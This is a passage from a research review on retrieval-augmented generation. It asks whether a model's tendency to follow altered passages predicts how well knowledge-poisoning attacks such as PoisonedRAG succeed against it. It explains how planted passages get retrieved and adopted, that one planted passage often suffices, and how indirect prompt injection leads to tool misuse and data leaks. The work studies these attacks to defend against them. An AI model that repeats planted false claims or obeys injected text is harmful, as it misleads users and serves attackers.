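# Does a model's readiness to follow false passages predict its vulnerability to poisoned retrieval?

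## The two measurements: following a false passage and poisoning a document collection

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to answer. Examples include chatbots that answer from a company's manuals and search engines that write a summary above their results. Some of the passages will be false. Researchers who study how models use evidence give a model a passage that contradicts its own answer and count how often it switches to the passage's answer. Security researchers plant false passages in the collection and count how often the system gives the planted answer. A reliable link between the two counts would be useful because testing a model with one altered passage is easier than running a full attack on a working system. It would also be awkward, because RAG relies on models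 taking new information from passages.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The set-up takes its name from the system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The system's document collection was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A program turned each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on related topics had similar vectors. The retriever turned each question into a vector too and picked the chunks that matched it best. The model then read the question with those chunks and wrote an answer.

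Lewis and colleagues called the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, its parametric memory and the document collection its non-parametric memory. The weights hold whatever the model can recite without consulting the collection. Changing a fact in the weights usually takes more training, while anyone who can edit a document can change a fact in the collection. The 2020 work presented this as an advantage, since swapping the collection updates the system as the world changes. It also means that an attacker who can edit the collection can change the facts the system retrieves without retraining the model.

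The system draws on both its weights and the retrieved passages to answer questions. On Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, its best version got 44.5% right, against 34.5% for T5-11B, a far larger model that answered without passages. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system still got 11.8% right, so the weights must have supplied at least part of those answers.

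### One question, asked twice

Suppose a tester asks a model whom the United States fought in the First World War, without supplying a passage, and the model answers Germany. This closed-book answer is the usual evidence of what is stored in the model's weights. The tester then takes a passage about the American declaration of war in April 1917, replaces Germany with Taiwan, and asks again with this counterfactual passage in the prompt. The model has adopted the passage's answer if it now answers Taiwan, and has kept its closed-book answer if it still answers Germany. If it gives a different answer, such as France, or declines to answer, it has followed neither source. The model's adoption rate is the share of cases, over many such questions, in which it gives the passage's answer when that answer conflicts with its closed-book one.

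The Taiwan example comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, where the model still answered Germany. A similar format is still in use in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), a paper on loading documents into a model's weights. The testers edit a passage to contradict a fact the model gets right unaided, then count how many answers match the edit and how many match the original.

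The result of a conflict test means little without the closed-book step, which checks whether the model can recall the fact on its own. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran conflict tests on 31 models and also asked each model for the same facts without a false statement. When a statement named the wrong author for a book, the smaller models almost never gave the true one. This is weak evidence that they deferred to the text, because the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the authors even without the false statement. On capital cities and official languages, models of 1.4 billion parameters and more recalled at least 85% of the facts, so there the test did measure whether a model followed the statement over its own memory.

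### The memorization ratio

Longpre and colleagues developed an automatic method for altering passages, called entity substitution. It works on questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number. Software replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another entity. In the standard version, the replacement is an entity of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. The researchers graded a sample by hand and found the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, against 91% of the untouched ones, so some of the test items were poor.

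They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the untouched passage. This is a weaker filter than a closed-book test, since a model can pass it by reading alone. They then sorted the model's answers to the altered passages into original answers, substitute answers and everything else. With p_o for the share of original answers and p_s for the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

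M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The formula leaves out answers that match neither source, so 1 − M is the rate at which a model follows the passage only among answers that match one of the two sources. The table shows how this affects two invented models and a real one. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) lists the real model's figures for the 2021 experiment, and the share of "neither" answers is the remainder.

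| Model | Original answer | Substitute answer | Neither | M | 1 − M | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Invented model B | 10% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| T5 model of Longpre and colleagues | 17% | 47% | 36% | 27% | 73% | 47% |

Models A and B have the same memorization ratio, but A repeats the false passage's answer twice as often. For the real model, 1 − M and the adoption rate differ by 26 points. Longpre and colleagues read a sample of 40 "neither" answers. Nearly half were inventions that appeared nowhere in the passage, and one in eight was a variant of the substitute that strict matching had missed, so the 47% adoption rate is probably a slight undercount. It is still the better number to compare with poisoning, because an attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and a model that responds to a strange passage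 by inventing a different one has not given it.

The 2021 findings are now dated. They concern T5 models that were trained on a single question set and read one passage at a time. From 60 million to 11 billion parameters, M rose with model size, from under 15% to at least 50% on questions that were in the training set or whose answers appeared in it. M also depended on the retriever used in training. Models trained on less relevant passages answered from their weights more often at test time, and models trained on passages certain to contain the answer rarely did.

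Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with up to 100 passages per question and a retriever that found the answer in nearly 90% of cases. When they altered every passage that mentioned the answer, M was 3.6% on Natural Questions. Much of the tendency to keep memorized answers seen in 2021 had come from the single-passage set-up. The effect of model size has held up better. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models keep the memorized answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across their 31 models, though families differ widely. They suggest that the balance between memory and context is "not a stable, model-level property", so a single number may not describe how readily a model follows a passage over its memory.

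When Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a date or number in a passage with a name or place, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. They were trying to cure this habit, but remarked that it may inadvertently make models partly robust to a poisoned index. The protection was mostly absent on questions with unfamiliar answers.

### False adoption and useful adoption

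Longpre and colleagues scored the substitute as the right response. They wanted models that keep up with a changing world, so they saw a model that answers "Germany" when the passage gives "Taiwan" as failing to use the passage. They were looking for context faithfulness, the degree to which an answer follows the supplied passages, whether or not they are true. A security researcher would mark the substitute as a failure.

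Two narrower rates remove the ambiguity. False adoption is how often a model gives the passage's answer when the passage is wrong and the model's closed-book answer was right. Useful adoption is how often it does so when the passage is right and its closed-book answer was wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues illustrate useful adoption with a model whose training ended before the 2026 World Cup final. The model will name Argentina as football's world champions, but it should change its answer when it reads that Spain won.

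A test with only false passages can measure only false adoption. Three invented models illustrate how such a test affects a ranking.

| Model | False adoption | Useful adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores every passage | 0% | 0% |
| Follows every passage | 100% | 100% |
| Judges passages, with errors | 20% | 90% |

Ranking models by false adoption alone puts a model that ignores every passage first, even though it gains nothing from retrieval, while ranking by context faithfulness alone puts a model that follows every passage first. Both measures are needed to show why a model that judges whether to trust each passage is preferable. *ClashEval* (2024) reports results in this split form, with separate figures for cases where only the model's prior answer is correct and cases where only the passage is correct.

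### Poisoning and the attack success rate

Knowledge poisoning means planting false passages in a searched collection so that a chosen question receives a chosen wrong answer. The attacker plants the passages before anyone asks the question, and they can persist across queries and sessions, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker picks a target question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a target answer, such as Tim Cook. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions for which the system's output contains the target answer.

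For the attack to work, the retriever has to return the planted passage and the model has to adopt its claim; *ToxicRAG* (2026) states both as requirements. The two can be put in one line:

ASR = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here r is the share of targeted questions for which the retriever returns a planted passage, a is the share of those questions on which the model gives the target answer, and b is the share of the remaining questions on which it does so. With r at 0.5, a at 0.8 and b at 0.1, the ASR is 45%. Raising r to 0.9 increases the ASR to 73%, even though the model is the same.

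A counterfactual test gives the model the false passage directly, which fixes r at 1, so it can estimate only a. That estimate is rough because the test conditions differ from those of an attack. The tester usually swaps a name in a real passage, while an attacker writes the passage for the purpose. The tested model may read a single text, but the attacked system reads several, some of them accurate. A careful tester also keeps only questions the model answered correctly without a passage. An attacker does not filter questions this way, so they include ones the model would have failed to answer correctly anyway.

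The term b is larger than one might guess. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which tend to need facts from more than one document. The target string appeared in 17 answers when the collection was clean and in 60 when it contained one planted passage per question. Reporting only the ASR of 60% would attribute to the attack some answers that would have contained the target string anyway.

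The usual count looks for the target string anywhere in the output, so an answer that mentions the false claim in order to reject it still scores as a success for the attacker. Dahal and Xiong had another language model judge the same 100 answers. It found that only 35 endorsed the planted answer and was uncertain about nine more. The problem gets worse under defences that make a model discuss conflicting evidence. Under their adaptation of one such defence, TrustRAG, the string count newly scored 20 answers as successes for the attacker. The researchers read all 20 and found that in 14 the model had named the planted answer while questioning or rejecting it.

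Zou and colleagues also compared string-matching counts with a human count and found them within eight points of it. The agreement may be better here because their attack gave the model up to five planted passages, which left little accurate text to contradict them. String matching looks acceptable for an undefended system given mostly false passages, but doubtful in other settings.

Some researchers use stricter definitions. *Architecture Matters* (2026) counts a success only when the target answer is present and the correct answer is absent, and *ToxicRAG* judges success by meaning instead of exact wording. ASRs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, and a comparison with adoption rates should at least use the same scoring rule for both. All of these definitions count an attack as failed whether the system answers correctly or declines to answer, though only a correct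 answer helps the person who asked.

### A false claim and a planted instruction

Planted text can contain a false claim, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, or an instruction to drop the user's question and do something else. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as an attack that embeds an instruction in outside material such as a web page, email or document. The attack succeeds when the model follows that instruction instead of the user's task, and it can lead to unauthorised tool use and data leaks.

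Prompt injection and false claims should be kept apart because their remedies differ. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces injection to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data, since user commands and untrusted documents reach the model as natural language in the same context window. The survey's ideal model reads untrusted text for information but does not follow instructions in it. Such a model could still repeat a passage's false claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, because it would be using the passage as intended. Counterfactual tests measure how a model responds to claims, so linking their results to whether it follows injected instructions would require separate evidence. The two attacks overlap when an injected instruction tells the model to give a particular wrong answer, which an ASR counts just as it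 would an answer caused by a false claim.

### Four meanings of "predict"

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, object that the memorization ratio gives one number for a whole model, although a model may follow passages more readily on some subjects than on others, and may follow some passages more readily than others. The same objection applies to a single adoption rate. The claim that adoption predicts vulnerability to poisoning could mean any of four things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

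1. Ranking models. If one model has a higher adoption rate than another, does it also have a higher ASR under the same attack? This is the question of someone choosing a model for a RAG system, and answering it takes both numbers for a good many models. Model size is a poor stand-in for the adoption rate. Larger models tend to keep memorized answers more often, yet in the HotpotQA test of Dahal and Xiong a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced the planted string on 57 questions of 100, against 60 for the 8-billion one. With a clean collection the counts were 8 and 17, so the attack added slightly more wrong answers to the larger model, though on 100 questions a gap that small may be chance.

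2. Ranking questions within one model. Are the questions on which a model gives way to an altered passage also the ones on which a planted passage succeeds? Du and colleagues supply a measure that fits, the susceptibility score, which is the average amount by which passages shift a model's answers to a given question about a given person, place or thing. In a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters, familiar entities had significantly lower scores than invented ones for 73 of 122 kinds of open question. A defender could use a ranking of this sort to decide which topics in a collection need guarding, even if adoption rates turned out to be useless for comparing models.

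3. Ranking passages. Does a passage that moves a model in a laboratory test also do well as a planted passage? For a passage c and a question q, the persuasion score of Du and colleagues compares the model's probabilities for each possible answer a with the passage and without it: the sum over all answers of p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]. It is zero when the passage changes nothing, and averaging it over passages gives the susceptibility score. It registers any shift, including a shift to some third answer, so a high score does not guarantee that the model repeats what the passage claims.

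4. Forecasting the effect of a deliberate change. If developers train or instruct a model to follow passages more closely, does its ASR go up, and by how much? Longpre and colleagues made such a change in 2021. They added altered passages to the training data, and M fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions from the training set, while accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose by seven points. They ran no poisoning attack on the retrained model. A correlation across existing models cannot fill that gap, because models that differ in adoption rate also differ in size, training data and much else, and any of these could be what moves the ASR. The test has to compare one model before and after the change, under the same attack.

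## The view that following passages is itself the vulnerability

On the simplest view, the two counts measure the same disposition, a readiness to take answers from passages whether the passages are true or false. Conflict tests measure this readiness with passages that researchers altered, and attackers exploit it with passages of their own. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) argue in *DenialRAG* that the habit of following coherent retrieved text, which lets a model use fresh information, also lets a poisoned passage override the model's stored knowledge. If that is right, a high adoption rate is itself the vulnerability, and a conflict test is an easy way to measure it.

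Models follow both helpful and adversarial passages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested two models on health questions. When either model was given a single document, a helpful one raised its rate of correct answers well above the level without retrieval, and an adversarial one often cut it to almost nothing. Two models are too few to tell whether those that gain most from helpful documents also lose most to adversarial ones.

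### The generation condition is a counterfactual test

The best argument for this view comes from Zou and colleagues' analysis of their own attack, PoisonedRAG. They derived two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The retrieval condition is that the retriever must include the passage among the texts it returns for the target question. The generation condition is that the model should give the target answer when that passage alone is its context. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) still lists both conditions as necessary for knowledge-corruption attacks.

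The retrieval condition follows from how RAG works, since a passage that isn't retrieved cannot affect the answer. The generation condition assumes that a passage able to produce the target answer alone is more likely to produce it among other texts. This condition is a counterfactual test without the closed-book step. The altered passage about the First World War would meet it for any model that answered "Taiwan". Without the closed-book step, the condition does not distinguish a model whose correct belief the passage overrode from one that had no prior belief.

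An attack does need both to get its texts retrieved and to have them make the false claim. On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues tested texts that made up all of the retrieved passages but made no false claim, and the model gave the target answer on 3% of questions. With texts that made the claim but were only 48% of the retrieved passages, it gave that answer on 69%. In the full attack, the texts were 96% of the retrieved passages and the rate was 97%.

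The attack's failures also resemble results from conflict tests. In some cases the model answered correctly even though every retrieved text was planted, because the planted text happened to mention the right answer. For example, one passage gave "sulfate ion" as the new name of the acetate ion, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate ion". Zou and colleagues connect such cases to the "parametric bias" reported in an earlier study of knowledge conflicts.

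### From an adoption rate to an attack success rate

The ASR formula splits the target questions by whether the retriever returns a planted passage:

ASR = r·a + (1 − r)·b

As before, r is the chance that the poisoned passage is retrieved, and a and b are the chances that the model gives the target answer with and without it. The passage is either retrieved or not, so the formula holds for any model and any attack and does not by itself support the view. The view adds the empirical claim that a conflict test gives a good estimate of a.

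In a standard RAG system the retriever does its work before the model reads anything, so two models behind the same retriever share the same r. The gap between their ASRs is then

ASR₁ − ASR₂ = r(a₁ − a₂) + (1 − r)(b₁ − b₂)

When r is close to 1, the second term is close to zero, and the model with the higher a has the higher ASR. When r is low, b can determine which model has the higher ASR, as it does for these two invented models.

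| Invented model | a | b | ASR if r = 0.9 | ASR if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.05 | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.15 | 55.5% | 28.5% |

Model X is far more ready than model Y to follow a planted passage, and it has a much higher attack success rate (ASR) when the attack usually gets its passages retrieved. If the retrieval rate r falls below one third, Y has the higher ASR because its baseline rate b is higher, meaning it gives the target answer more often without the attacker's help. Published attacks mostly have a high r. The planted texts of Zou and colleagues filled between 89% and 100% of the retrieved places on their three question sets, so differences in r and b could do little to change a ranking of models.

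A measured adoption rate can stand in for a when the test matches the attack in its passages, surrounding text, prompt, scoring rule and questions. A mismatch in the questions is easy to overlook, and its effect can be calculated. It arises because a careful conflict test filters out questions that the model cannot answer unaided, while an attacker does not. Let k be the share of the attacker's questions that pass this filter, f the false adoption rate on them, and g the rate at which the model gives the target answer on the rest. Then

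a = k·f + (1 − k)·g

With invented values of k = 0.6, f = 0.55 and g = 0.95, a is 0.71. Using the 55% as an estimate of a would therefore understate it by 16 points, even with perfect retrieval. The filter can also hide differences between models. Two models with the same f and g will have different ASRs if one has a larger k because it can answer more of the questions without retrieval.

Measured results are consistent with this. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) counts only cases in which the model initially had the right answer. When the whole context was false, GPT-4o abandoned that answer in 56.8% of these cases and LLaMA-3.1 in 56.3%. Some of the new answers may have matched neither source, so the rate of false adoption could be lower. The PoisonedRAG experiments had much higher ASRs, around 95%. The models and passages differ, so restricting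 the count to questions the model initially got right need not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it. Zou and colleagues chose PoisonedRAG's target questions at random, without checking what the model knew. With a clean collection, their default system answered 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly, so on the other 30% the attacker often had no correct answer to displace.

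### An early test with altered passages

In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2023), Pan, Kan and colleagues came close to running both measurements on the same models. They added false versions of Wikipedia passages to a collection of one million real ones and tested five question-answering models. In their targeted attack, software replaced the answer to a known question with a different one, much as Longpre and colleagues did in their conflict test, but the altered passage then had to compete with the rest of the collection for retrieval. A passage with a made-up answer ranked first for 47% of questions.

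Accuracy fell by a relative average of 53% across the five models. The best model, DeBERTa-V3, dropped from 62.3% of answers exactly right to 29.5%. False passages written without particular questions in mind did less harm, reducing accuracy by about 22% for the largest mixture. Passages that people had edited by hand reduced accuracy by about 8%, though there were far fewer of them.

These results show that passages of the kind used in conflict tests can do serious damage as poison, but they are weaker evidence about a model's readiness to follow false passages. The five models were extractive, meaning they answered by copying a span from the retrieved text. They could not answer from memory, so they could resist a false passage only by copying from a different one. Pan and colleagues also measured lost accuracy, so a wrong answer counted whether or not it was the planted one.

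They ran a second test that bears directly on ranking. On 500 questions, they skipped retrieval and gave each model the true passage and three false versions of it. The table compares the share of correct answers each model lost in this test with the share it lost when the same kinds of false passage were in the collection. The percentages are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Loss when given the passages directly | Loss with a polluted collection |
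|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 22% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 21% | 22% |
| Longformer | 18% | 20% |
| ELECTRA | 18% | 23% |
| DeBERTa-V3 | 14% | 23% |

DeBERTa-V3 coped best when given the passages directly but was among the worst hit when it had to retrieve them. This is the opposite of what the view predicts, but it is weak evidence. The comparison covers only five models, their losses in the right-hand column differ by less than three points, and the direct test guaranteed a true passage while the retriever often failed to find one. The result does show that a clear difference on the direct test can disappear in a full system.

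### PoisonedRAG and its eight models

Zou and colleagues' attack was much stronger, and the models they tested could answer from memory. They planted five passages for each of 100 target questions per dataset. The Natural Questions collection held 2,681,468 clean texts, and the retriever passed five texts to the model. The ASR was 97% with Google's PaLM 2, although the attacker had no access to the retriever or the model. The table gives the ASR for all eight models on Natural Questions, HotpotQA, and MS-MARCO, which is built on web documents.

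| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 95% | 98% | 91% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| Vicuna-33B | 91% | 96% | 89% |

All eight models are now several generations old, so the rates at which they gave the planted answer are only of historical interest. The pattern fits the view in one respect, because models from different developers, with very different amounts of knowledge, all gave the planted answer when the retrieved text was nearly all false. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 was no safer than a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. A model's own knowledge seems to offer little protection when nearly all the text it reads is planted.

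### One planted passage is usually enough

A high ASR with five passages could mean that the model would follow any one of them alone, as in a conflict test, or that it accepts the false answer only because several passages agree. Dahal and Xiong distinguished these explanations by removing passages and repeating the questions, using PoisonedRAG passages on 100 Natural Questions items with Llama-3-8B.

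The number of answers containing the target string rose from 2 with a clean collection to 92 with five planted passages per question, so 90 answers had flipped. When the researchers removed only the planted passages from the context, 87 of the 90 flipped back. They then restored the planted passages one at a time, and in 91 of the 92 successful cases at least one passage produced the target answer by itself. The same was true of all 96 successful cases on HotpotQA and all 95 successful cases with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

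This is the strongest experimental support for the view. Most successful attacks did not depend on several passages agreeing. The HotpotQA test also closely matches the generation condition, because the five planted texts had filled the whole context, so the model answered from one false passage alone.

The result is still weaker than an adoption rate. It covers only questions on which the attack had already worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often a single passage fails. It also required only one success from up to five passages. If each passage had an independent 60% chance of working alone, at least one of five would work 99% of the time. A flip here means the target string was absent before and present afterwards. Dahal and Xiong did not select questions that the model could answer unaided, so some of the 90 flips replaced one wrong answer with another.

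### The ceiling objection

Adoption rates can predict which models are more vulnerable only if the models differ in vulnerability. On Natural Questions, the attack success rates for the eight models in the PoisonedRAG table range from 88% to 97%. A model with a true rate of 95% would usually score between 90% and 99% on 100 questions, as seven of the eight do. Perhaps only Vicuna-7B differs from the rest. The other seven rates are too close to rank reliably, so a weak correlation with adoption rates here would not refute the view. The uniformly high rates don't confirm it either, because an attack that defeats every model would produce them whatever caused the failures.

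The order of the models by ASR also varies across datasets. The rank correlation, calculated from the table, is 0.83 between Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, but 0.35 between Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 0.09 between HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. GPT-4 is tied for the highest ASR on Natural Questions but has the lowest on HotpotQA. There may be no stable order, or a ceiling effect may be hiding it.

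Part of the ceiling comes from the number of planted passages. Dahal and Xiong repeated the attack with Mistral-7B, and with one planted passage per HotpotQA question, the target string appeared in 80 of its answers, compared with 60 for Llama-3-8B. With five passages, the counts were 100 and 96, so the gap shrank from 20 to 4. The number of passages also matters in attacks on fact-checking systems. The attack in *ADMIT* (2025) had an ASR of at least 85% with five planted passages and somewhat above 50% with one. A weaker attack is therefore better for comparing models, even if a defender worries more about the stronger one.

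The scoring also inflates the measured attack success rate. It counted 92 of 100 answers on Natural Questions as successes, but when a language model judged all 100, it found that 59 endorsed the planted claim and was uncertain about 25. The true rate is probably between 59% and 84%, which leaves more room for models to differ than 92% does.

Attack success also stays well below the ceiling for some models. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared ten models and found Claude much more resistant than the rest, especially to targeted attacks. So the objection limits what the early PoisonedRAG figures can prove, but the question can still be answered. Doing so requires attacks that fail fairly often and models that differ.

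### What the view predicts

If one disposition explains both measurements, models should rank in roughly the same order of vulnerability from one attack to another. With the same retriever and scoring, the model that most often repeats an altered passage should also be the one most often misled by a planted passage written in a different style. Large reversals, with one model weak against the first attack and strong against the second, would count against the view. *KEPo* (2026), which describes an attack on systems that organise their documents as a graph, attributes the variation in its attack success rate to differences in how models handle conflicts between their own knowledge and injected knowledge. The view depends on this explanation, but the paper offers it only as a comment on the results, and testing it would require an adoption rate for each model.

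The view also predicts what happens when developers change a model. With r and b fixed, the formula gives

change in ASR = r × change in a

If training or a new instruction lowers adoption by 20 points and r is 0.9, the ASR should fall by 18 points (again with invented numbers). This prediction is more demanding than a correlation because it specifies the size of the effect as well as its direction. If adoption fell but the ASR did not change, that would mean the conflict test had measured something other than a.

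In its strict form, the view holds that a model has only one general readiness to follow passages. Developers would then be unable to make the model less likely to accept planted claims without also making it less likely to accept corrections. A model that rejected most planted passages but still changed its answer when a true passage corrected it would show that false adoption can fall without useful adoption falling too.

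## The view that adoption depends on the passage, the question and the task

On a second view, how often a model gives the passage's answer depends on the wording of the passage, the text beside it, the subject of the question and the instructions in the prompt. If so, a model has no single general readiness to follow passages, and its adoption rate would reflect the test as much as the model itself.

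Variation in adoption rates across passages, questions and tasks undermines a ranking of models only if it changes their order. If better-written passages raised every model's rate by 30 points, for example, the order would stay the same, and a defender could still use the rates to choose between models. Most of the research reports rates rather than rankings, so finding the order requires comparing the published figures.

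### Stubborn and pliable versions of the same model

In early tests where a passage contradicted a model's memorized answer, models often gave the memorized answer anyway. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the way the passages were altered caused this, because swapping a name leaves the rest of the text pointing to the old answer. One of their swapped passages called London the capital of the USA and then mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C.

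The researchers asked eight models questions without a passage and had each model explain its answer. They then picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, since it probably had no firm answer to them. Finally, each model read the contrary passage and chose between its own answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

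When the only evidence was a passage with a swapped name, the models tended to keep their own answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The same models mostly switched when the only evidence was a passage written by ChatGPT. The researchers read 50 cases in which a model had kept its own answer and found that most involved common sense that is hard to override, or passages that did not directly contradict the model's answer.

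With an added passage supporting their own answers, the models once again seemed reluctant to change them. The table gives the memorization ratio, which is the share of answers that match the model's memory among those that match either its memory or the contradicting passage. PopQA asks for single facts about people, places and things, while StrategyQA asks true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. Some of the passages in this part came from Wikipedia or human annotators.

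| Model | PopQA, two contrary passages | PopQA, one passage on each side | StrategyQA, two contrary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 65.4% | 13.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 52.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 58.4% | 11.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 58.4% | 11.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 51.7% | 32.1% |

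The ranking of the models changes along with the level. With two contrary passages, Vicuna-7B kept its own answer least often of the models on PopQA and most often on StrategyQA. The rank correlation, calculated from the table, is 0.12 between those two conditions and 0.30 between the two PopQA conditions.

The order of the passages can also reverse a comparison between models. When the passage supporting the model's own answer came first, Llama 2 7B had a memorization ratio of 33% and ChatGPT 47%, so Llama looked easier to sway. When the contrary passage came first, the ratios were 83% and 40%, so ChatGPT looked easier to sway. Llama 2 7B tended to follow the last passage, while ChatGPT slightly favored the first.

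This is good evidence against a fixed ranking, though some of the changes in order may come from the method. The questions differed between models because the test starts from each model's own answers. With two contrary PopQA passages, six of the eight models also fall within three points of each other. GPT-4 was fairly consistent, with the highest or second-highest ratio in every PopQA mix that contained a contrary passage.

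The test also mixes adoption of false passages with adoption of correct ones. Xie and colleagues kept questions that the model had answered incorrectly, and ChatGPT had answered only 45% of the PopQA questions correctly. One model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the contrary passage correctly named Otto Preminger. A user would want the model to switch in that case. The results show how readily models change their answers, but they do not show separately how often models are misled.

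### Scores for one passage and one question

If adoption varies this much, it makes sense to measure it below the level of the model, as the persuasion and susceptibility scores of Du and colleagues do. With ψ(c, q) for the persuasion score of passage c on question q, the susceptibility score of the question is the average of ψ over passages, weighted by how likely each passage is. It also equals a difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

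χ(q) = Σ p(c) × ψ(c, q) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q)

A is the answer, C is the passage and H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is. The right-hand side is therefore how much uncertainty disappears once we know which passage the model read. If the passage completely determines the answer, χ equals all of the original uncertainty. The first term, H(A | q), is calculated from the average of the model's answers over the passages.

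Three invented questions illustrate this. Each has two possible answers, A and B, and two equally likely passages, one for each answer. Where the model has its own belief, it believes A.

| Subject of the question | Chance of A after the passage for A | Chance of A after the passage for B | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous war | 95% | 85% | 0.01 |
| A minor war | 95% | 55% | 0.12 |
| A made-up war | 95% | 5% | 0.49 |

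For the minor war, the average chance of A is 75%, which has an entropy of 0.56. The entropies after the two passages are 0.20 and 0.69, which average 0.44, so the difference is 0.12. If the model always gives its more likely answer, it sticks with A for both the famous war and the minor one, so the memorization ratio is the same for both. The susceptibility score shows that the model was close to changing its answer on the minor war, and a slightly stronger passage might have been enough.

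Unlike the memorization ratio, the scores also cover passages that agree with the model, but they only partly indicate its final answer. Du and colleagues tested a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, comparing passages that got the model to give their answer with passages that left its original answer in place. The successful passages had significantly higher persuasion scores on 59% of topics with open questions, but on only 34% of topics with yes-or-no questions. Forecasting attack success would still require counting the model's answers.

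The scores show which features make a passage persuasive. Passages that mentioned the person or thing in the question influenced the models more than passages that did not, on at least 95% of open-question topics at every model size. Adding a word such as "definitely" helped on yes-or-no questions but seldom on open ones. Negated statements influenced the models more on some topics and less on others. These results come from Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters reading short template sentences, so the details may not apply to current models reading full pages.

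### Relevance counts for more than credibility

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found a similar effect of relevance with real web pages. They collected pages on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave a model one extract arguing for yes and one for no. An extract's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agrees with it. They paired each extract with at least five opposing ones, in both orders, and tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat.

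Edits that made a page look more relevant to the question raised its win rate substantially, even when they barely changed its style. Scientific references, a confident tone and extra information, which people consider when they judge a website's credibility, had little effect or made the page less convincing. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate how convincing an extract was, the ratings also had little relation to its win rate.

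A retriever will return a planted passage only if it is closely related to the target question. If that relevance also helps sway models on factual questions, as it does on contested ones, a conflict test that uses loosely related passages would underestimate the attack. However, the models tested date from 2023, and contested questions have no agreed answer, so a passage's win rate on them does not measure how often models adopt false claims.

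### Passages from the open web

Both the template sentences and the ChatGPT passages are artificial. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked whether models treat ordinary search results the same way. They took 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites, searched for each on Google and Bing, and kept the best-matching extracts. Human annotators marked whether each extract supported the claim, refuted it or did not settle it. The resulting dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-evidence pairs.

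They compared the search results with CounterFact, an artificial dataset of short template statements with one fact changed, and ConflictQA, the artificial dataset that Xie and colleagues built. The search results were longer and more hedged. Artificial passages nearly always take a clear stance and contain enough information to decide the claim, but half of the search results did not.

The researchers asked two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, to label each claim true, false or undecided, with and without the evidence. Their measure, accumulated context usage (ACU), starts with the change in the probability of each label t:

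- if the probability rises, Δ(t) = (P_with − P_without) / (1 − P_without)
- if it falls, Δ(t) = (P_with − P_without) / P_without

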